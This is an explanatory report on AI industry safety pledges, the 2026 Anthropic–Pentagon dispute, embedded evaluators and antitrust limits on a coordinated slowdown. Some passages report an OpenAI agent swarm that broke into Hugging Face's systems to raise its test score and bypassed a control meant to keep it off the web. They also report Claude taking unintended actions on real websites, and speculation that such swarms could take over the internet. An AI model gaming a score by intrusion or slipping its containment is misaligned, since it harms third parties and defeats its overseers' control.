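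In April, more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, as AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported. The next day, Google signed a contract allowing its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". The contract says that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording does not oblige the government to comply. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, also read the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that prevented a lawful use.

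By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, or roughly half a percent of Alphabet's workforce. Nearly 5 percent had signed the Maven letter. Some employees in 2026 had not heard of the deal, but Google also had more to fear from refusing. In 2018 it could leave Maven without being punished, but by 2026 it had seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from much of its market. Staff still had some success in arguments about weapons. The Next Web reported that in February Google had left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms, after an internal ethics review.

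On 1 May the Defense Department announced classified-network agreements with eight companies, which *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) lists as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic's refusal had not deprived the military of advanced AI. If OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's xAI had insisted on the same two limits as Anthropic, the government would have had no comparable American supplier, but each gained by signing while Anthropic refused.

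According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company in its lawsuit, as did several investor groups.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. A judge in California suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing. The law at issue there concerns sabotage by an adversary, but Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. The judge added that the Defense Department was free to choose another supplier.

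The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., however, refused in April to suspend the designation under the other law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Defense Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses that the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

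Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the Washington case, argues that elected officials should set the terms of war and that a private supplier should not be able to veto lawful operations. This is a good reason for an army to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to punish the company's unrelated business. Anthropic accepted that the army could change suppliers and offered to help with the move. Katsas's worry is harder to dismiss, because a buyer cannot fully inspect how a model will behave, but it applies to every AI supplier.

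On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision would let the government punish companies for refusing its demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to hear it. For now, a company considering a similar refusal can't know how severely the government may lawfully punish it.

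The government has not consistently treated Anthropic as a threat. Apart from the courts, the company's best protection was that parts of the government wanted its product. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, an under secretary wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, which the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began to use. In September, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described an administration still divided over the company.

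### Leaving or staying

In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had founded a non-profit AI safety laboratory, urged others to follow them in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

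The case for safety staff leaving a company is that they help it go faster, because their work makes models easier to sell and their presence reassures recruits, customers and legislators. People who leave can also speak more freely and take their skills to a university, a government institute or a non-profit. But some join a competitor or start one, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly over safety.

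Those who stay can reply that the company would replace them with someone who worries less. They can work on the most capable models, argue against a release before it happens and notice dangers that outsiders can't see. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, but he judged current models low-risk and stayed. Anthropic makes the same argument for its own place at the frontier. The weakness in both cases is that careful people also speed up the race. Robinson decided to leave even though an insider in his job might be expected to make a difference.

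An employee who can change a company's decisions, for example by delaying a dangerous release, may do more good by staying. If management ignores the employee's warnings, staying mostly helps the company's reputation.

When supporters of a halt resign one at a time, they also weaken the supporters who stay. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers would support a halt. If 200 of them leave and the company does not replace them, supporters fall from 30 percent of the staff to 12.5 percent. Those who have left can also no longer threaten to resign. Staff could avoid both problems by promising to resign only if, say, half the research staff made the same promise, similar to a minimum participation clause in a treaty. OpenAI's employees came close to this in 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave together.

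Public attention to AI risk rose sharply after Coxon's resignation, and three rival chief executives endorsed a slower pace that same month. His departure probably helped make the subject urgent. The executives' proposals are harder to credit to him, because Amodei attributed his own to the acceleration in AI progress he had seen since the summer. Amodei promised in September to admit evaluators, and in October Anthropic admitted six embedded evaluators from the non-profit METR. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. Neither company is known to have changed its plans because of a particular resignation.

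An earlier departure from OpenAI had a clearer effect. When Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported in May that OpenAI could cancel the shares of people who refused, the company apologised and released former employees from those agreements. The demand was specific and supported by documents, and meeting it cost OpenAI little, far less than slowing down would.

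## Pledges among rival AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Google made its 2018 pledge on weapons under pressure from its own staff, and the pledge bound no other company. AI companies have usually made their safety promises together, or expecting rivals to make similar ones. These promises are all voluntary. Between 2023 and 2026 they became more detailed, and several gained exceptions that release a company if a rival goes ahead.

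### The early promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, for example, to let outside experts test new models before release and to protect model weights, the files of numbers that a thief could use to run a model. None of the commitments limited what they could build. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen signatories on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored 83 percent, but the average was 53 percent overall and 17 percent for protecting weights. The study probably understates what the companies did, since a company that guarded its weights well without disclosing it would have scored nothing for doing so. But a rival deciding whether to trust these companies sees only what they disclose.

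At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, each promised to define a level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each company chose its own level and judged for itself whether a model had reached it. In 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety report. Google denied the accusation and faced no further consequences.

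Anthropic had made a stricter promise in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy matched each level of dangerous capability with a set of safeguards, and committed the company to pause training more powerful models if the safeguards were not ready. The pause did not depend on what rivals did, except that Anthropic could loosen its limits, after consulting governments, if a rogue state or another reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

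### How the exceptions grew

In October 2024 Anthropic added a wider exception in a footnote to its policy. It might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems were, including its own, and press the US government to regulate them. Google also warned in its February 2025 framework that its use of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers used them.

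OpenAI followed in April 2025 with a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a model needs. In announcing it, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, and it must also announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

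Anthropic's revision of February 2026 went furthest. It separated the commitments the company would keep regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic would publish regular reports on its models' risks. It would delay development only if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not have helped anyone.

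Anthropic published the revision on 24 February, the same day Hegseth gave it three days to drop its limits on military use. Anthropic kept those limits at the risk of losing billions of dollars, so it doesn't abandon every promise that becomes expensive. But a long pause would have left it behind the leading companies, and its whole strategy depends on being one of them.

### What an exception does to a promise

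A company that holds back while its rivals go ahead gets the worst result in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. An exception for that case protects the company by making its restraint conditional on theirs. The exception may also make the promise more believable, because it was always hard to imagine Anthropic pausing indefinitely while OpenAI and Google trained larger models, and a rival would have been unwise to rely on such a pause.

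The drawback is that the promise now depends on the least careful rival. Suppose a company has four rivals, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent, so the condition for using the exception would probably be met within the year. OpenAI would still have to be safer than that rival, but it could be only slightly safer if it judged that overall risk would barely rise.

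OpenAI and Anthropic both justified their exceptions partly by arguing that a second dangerous model adds little risk once the first is available. This is a good argument about misuse. A terrorist who wants help making a pathogen needs only one model that will give it, so a second company's safeguards may no longer stop him. The argument is poor when the risk is losing control of AI, because each system can go wrong separately. If each of two unsafe systems has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the second raises the total risk from 10 to 19 percent. OpenAI would therefore struggle to meet its own conditions for relaxing its safeguards against loss of control.

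Outsiders can partly check whether OpenAI's exception applies, since a rival's release is public and OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment. Anthropic's condition for a delay depends on its own view of its lead and of the danger. On 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), so Anthropic could fairly be called the leader. But the company had judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to be low as of July. The evaluator METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but in its October review METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If the risk were in fact high, Anthropic might not know that its condition for a delay had been met.

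### From June to 12 September 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic raised the idea of a pause. Its *When AI builds itself* described the company handing more and more of AI development to AI systems, a trend that might end with a system able to design and build its own successor. Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its software in May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. But Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced companies near the frontier, in more than one country, would "agree to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic conceded that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange, but said it would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going.

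This condition resembles a treaty's minimum participation clause, but a treaty states how many members it needs and has a text for them to sign. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* said the company had given few specifics. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't think the company was genuinely calling for a slowdown and that he thought Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead".

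OpenAI took a different position that week. It argued that democratic governments must set the rules, rather than companies acting alone, and that no single company should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In its proposal for a federal framework, OpenAI pointed out that the US government has classified intelligence and secure computing facilities that no company can match, which is a sensible reason to involve the government. This position left OpenAI waiting for the federal government, whereas Anthropic was waiting for its rivals.

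OpenAI did pause model training alone a few weeks later, at least briefly. During a cybersecurity test, a swarm of its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to get a higher score. Altman said the breach had forced the pause, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. A frontier company can evidently halt training without an agreement when the problem is its own and it needs to find out what went wrong. Some OpenAI researchers also signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", a phrase Amodei then adopted.

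In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI progress had sped up since the summer, which he attributed to AI helping to build its successors, and there had been the Hugging Face breach. He thought a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months, using a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He used "pacing" to mean that companies would continue training but take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators would confirm it.

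Within nine hours the heads of three rival companies or laboratories had responded. Berkowitz gives the times, all on the US East Coast:

| Time on 12 September | Who | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Published his essay and its three steps |
| 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" |
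| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction was correct, but the details needed work |

Embedded evaluators were the only one of the three steps that Anthropic had committed to on its own, and the Associated Press reported four days later that OpenAI had also committed to them. The other two steps still depended on rival companies, China, and government help with competition law. Musk and Hassabis had endorsed the general direction, but Berkowitz observed that the companies still had to agree on what "slow" meant.

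They also had a political reason to speak publicly. Legislators were asking the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Wanting to avoid a crackdown doesn't make a company insincere, but an announcement alone would serve that aim.

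### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that each company should set up:

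1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

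Trump called the voluntary White House AI safety accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord created no new legal requirements and set no penalty for ignoring it. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices. Zuckerberg, who had resisted a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, could sign because the accord does not require a slowdown.

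Existing practices had sometimes failed. Deutscher notes that the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed a mechanism that should have kept it off the web. Outside testing of such mechanisms is therefore useful even if the company would have built them anyway. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks treated the work as finished.

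The accord had no deadlines at first. In October a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work and told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December it agreed dates with the six companies, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

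| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (an aim only) |

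The dates make the accord easier to check, since by January anyone can ask a company to name its auditor. They are less useful for judging the quality of the audit, because no date fixes when the auditors must finish and the minimum standards are internal. A company would meet the deadline even if it hired an auditor in December and showed it very little. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) includes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that the accord leaves the consequences of missing its terms unclear.

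### What the companies did next

Anthropic described the terms for its six METR evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). They have employee-like access, and Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's terms, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), cover METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. An agreed scope could prevent an assessor from following a problem into another part of the company, whereas employee-like access should allow this.

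METR now works inside both companies, so it might notice if one were secretly racing ahead of the other, which is the use Fudenberg and Koh saw for embedded evaluators. But this only helps if the rival learns of the cheating, and a company may redact information about the progress of its unreleased models. It would be more useful for evaluators to confirm that a company has kept to an agreed pace, without revealing how capable its models are, than to publish a general safety report, but the companies have not yet agreed on a pace.

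OpenAI's delayed share offering is less of a sacrifice than it looks, because it doesn't leave the company short of money for training. On the day of the accord, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. It also launched a range of products that would make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Staying private may still protect OpenAI from shareholders who want speed.

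In his November essay, Amodei turned the three steps into five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its successors without people), and pacing of the frontier in general. He wrote that Anthropic had already taken "first steps towards voluntarily following this framework" and hoped to formalise them over time. Of the five, only embedded evaluation has published terms that an outsider can compare with the company's conduct. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise does not depend on any rival, but Anthropic alone would decide when it applied.

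The release dates of new models show no sign of a slowdown. Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late October (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in mid-November. By 17 November Claude Fable 5.2 was first and Astra second. The lead had changed hands within about three weeks, some two months after the heads of AI work at all three companies called for a slower pace.

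Release dates are a rough guide to whether progress has slowed. Work on these models probably began before September, so a slowdown that started then might not show until 2027, and the companies might have released even sooner without their pledges. A company could also follow Amodei's definition by spending longer on safeguards while its research continued at full speed, and release dates would not show this. Still, no public measurement shows that AI progress has slowed since 12 September, and Amodei wrote in November that "now everything is happening faster".

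Anthropic held back in one narrow way, without waiting for OpenAI or Google to do the same. In October, after Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It reported the suspension in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The suspension probably gave its rivals little advantage.

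### Whether AI companies can police themselves

Karpf thinks Amodei's plan will fail because it relies on the industry to regulate itself. Supervisors can work inside a bank because the government requires the bank to admit them and can fine it heavily, but an AI company can make its evaluators leave. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for one, he argues, and the money to match that salary would have to come from people invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

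Amodei calls his answer a race to the top. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some people choose to work there because of it. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He does not mean that Anthropic should rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

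Companies have copied practices that required little sacrifice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's first one, and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators within days of Anthropic doing so. It is harder to show that they acted because of Anthropic's example. By the autumn of 2026, companies also faced pressure to adopt such practices from Congress, the White House and the fallout of the Hugging Face breach, and Amodei's evidence about recruits is his own recollections.

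The exceptions spread as well. Anthropic added its footnote about rivals in October 2024, Google published its warning in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Competition for staff apparently did little to stop this, perhaps because recruits notice whether a company has a safety policy more readily than they notice what its footnotes allow. Anthropic then gave up its pledge to pause unconditionally, which was the strictest example that the others might have been asked to match. Nobody yet knows whether rivals would copy a company that slowed down, because no leading company has visibly done so for long.

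Karpf's prediction fits what happened to the pause well, since Anthropic rewrote that promise when keeping it might have meant falling behind. It fits the evaluators less well so far. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report five days after the company announced the new access. It also disclosed something a captured auditor would have kept to itself, that examples withheld from the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's policy has been not to take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits.

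But METR's criticism did not oblige Anthropic to do anything. Six evaluators can embarrass a company while it gives them access, but they cannot delay a model it wants to sell. Arthur Andersen had audited Enron for sixteen years when Enron collapsed, and after only a few months it is too soon to know how many of these evaluators will end up working for Anthropic.

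## Competition law and legislation: binding all rivals at once

AI companies that wanted to slow development together could replace their loose pledges with a contract. Each would promise not to exceed a certain speed, an auditor would check, and a company that cheated would pay the others. Such a contract may be illegal in the United States, because competition law (called antitrust law there) generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less or release products later. A statute ordering every company to slow down would avoid this problem and would also bind unwilling companies.

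### Why a joint slowdown can be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), a legal analysis of Anthropic's June proposal, warns that a court could see a coordinated pause as a limit on output, since rivals would be agreeing not to develop or sell something.

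A case against American carmakers shows why this suspicion is reasonable. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed to develop pollution controls jointly, share the patents and install new devices only on agreed dates. Under such an agreement, no carmaker had to worry that a rival would sell a cleaner car first. According to the complaint, the companies agreed in 1964 to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. That June the state approved devices made by independent firms, which under Californian law made exhaust controls compulsory on 1966 models. By August the carmakers had found that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment. The defendants settled in autumn 1969 without admitting guilt. The settlement, a consent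 decree enforceable by a court, barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license their shared patents free of charge.

The carmakers slowed down a safety technology, whereas the AI companies propose to slow down the technology that needs safeguards. But the carmakers' arrangement also began as shared safety research. If AI companies agreed to introduce a new safeguard only when all of them were ready, every company would have to wait for the slowest one.

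In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the defence that AI companies would most want to use, that competition makes their products dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics code forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competition on price would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It declined to consider whether the ban made anyone safer, because so many products can cause serious harm that an exception for dangerous ones would amount to repealing the Act. An industry that thinks competition is too dangerous has to ask Congress for an exemption.

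Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who were never their customers. A company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation, because private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government doesn't.

### What companies can do together

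How risky cooperation is depends mainly on whether companies give up their freedom to decide for themselves:

| What the companies do | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Jointly ask Congress for a law | Lawful, even if the law would reduce competition |
| Share safety research and incident reports, or write common testing standards | Usually lawful, if they don't also share prices or product plans |
| Slow down independently, each for its own reasons | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
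| Sign separate contracts with one auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Doubtful |
| Agree on a maximum speed or a release date | Most likely to be illegal |

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the arrangement with a single auditor. Under their plan, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses, and other developers pause work on similar models until they know how to make them safe. Felstead considers separate contracts easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. METR could face this problem if its findings ever triggered pauses at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

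Verification and penalties make a pause believable, but they also prove that an agreement exists and reveal its terms. A vague promise is safer in court, though less useful to a rival deciding whether to slow down. Courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so a company could not sue a rival that broke one.

Even lawful cooperation may not happen if employees need a lawyer's approval for every conversation. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems in 2025, they used only models already on the market, possibly because sharing unreleased ones would have attracted regulators' attention. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has discussed how to identify distillation of its members' models. Its director testified that antitrust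 concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports this testimony but concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September, Amodei wrote that some of the coordination he wanted was "legally challenging". He asked the US government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The two statements can be reconciled, because OpenAI could admit outside evaluators without anyone's permission but might need permission to agree on a speed limit with its rivals.

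On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division. They alleged that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and asked for triple damages and a court order to end the alleged agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as a sign that he knew the plan was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as a sign of intent.

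The plaintiffs do not object to any company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for an exemption, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Their case looks weak on the public evidence. Musk's "Dario is right" does not commit SpaceX to anything, and rivals may lawfully hold the same opinion. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, which is stronger evidence, though how strong depends largely on what they discussed. To win damages, the plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something, which is hard without evidence of a slowdown. By 3 October no court had certified a class of subscribers on whose behalf they could sue, according to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*. Even a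 weak case may make executives say less in public about slowing down.

The Trump administration was hostile to an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an exemption at the same time. Godoy (2026) noted in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. A later Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, concerned a broad exemption that companies had sought from Congress and regulators. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who often criticises technology companies, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one.

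Critics of corporate power also objected. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao called the request "a ruse" and offered a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". The accusation would be fair against a company that delayed lawful safety work because it had no exemption, but Anthropic brought in evaluators within weeks. It is also fair against a broad exemption, which could protect deals that have little to do with safety. It is less convincing against a narrow exemption for speed limits, because they carry the greatest legal risk.

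Specialists mostly wanted something between a refusal and an exemption. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts about the question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that limited competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the respondents, but its members might have been expected to favour an exemption, so the result is hard to attribute to self-interest.

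### Ways to make cooperation legal

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. ProMarket suggests this as a check to keep AI companies' joint security work from turning into a cartel. A letter can take months, but during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 the antitrust agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. A more serious drawback is that a letter doesn't prevent subscribers or states from suing.

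General guidance has the same weakness. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, over Ferguson's dissent, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on new ones. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, welcomed the inquiry and argued that cooperation between AI companies can increase competition. New guidelines could list the kinds of safety work the agencies will not challenge and explain when the agencies would weigh the benefits of a pause.

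Only a statute protects companies from private plaintiffs. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits the damages for joint research but excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific risk. The Defense Production Act already protects companies that follow a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government, so the president could convene the AI companies and approve a plan without new legislation. A president who opposes a slowdown is unlikely to do so.

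In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act with two House members. The bill would protect companies that share information or coordinate delays to reduce certain serious risks, including AI-assisted weapons, a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or shut down AI, and dangerous self-improvement. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. In court, they would have to prove they acted in good faith and solely to reduce the risk.

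The Just Security article, written by people who helped shape the bill, says these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. The word "exclusively" may also deter honest companies, since nearly any delay saves somebody money. More importantly, the bill permits a joint slowdown but does not require one. A company that preferred to race could stay out, and its rivals would then have as much reason to race as before.

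A government agency could instead write the safety standards after consulting the companies. The companies would then have less need to negotiate with one another and less opportunity to use those talks for other purposes. But if the standards were voluntary, a company could ignore them.

### What a statute changes

In the opening section's prisoner's dilemma, a law removes the one-point gain from going ahead if the expected penalty, meaning the penalty times the chance of being caught, is more than one point. If regulators catch half of all violations, the penalty must be more than two points. In a stag hunt, a company needs only reasonable confidence that its rivals will obey the law. A law also largely removes the antitrust problem, because companies that obey it are not conspiring.

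This works only if the law can stop a company from going ahead. Three states have passed laws on frontier AI, and members of Congress have put forward three larger proposals:

| Law or proposal | Position in early December 2026 | Could it stop a company? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only by holding a company to its own published safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No. It requires published frameworks and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
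| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | No. It adds yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Yes, if the government blocks a dangerous model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Yes. An advanced model would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow |

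California requires a large AI developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, which turns a voluntary pledge into a legal duty. But the developer can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

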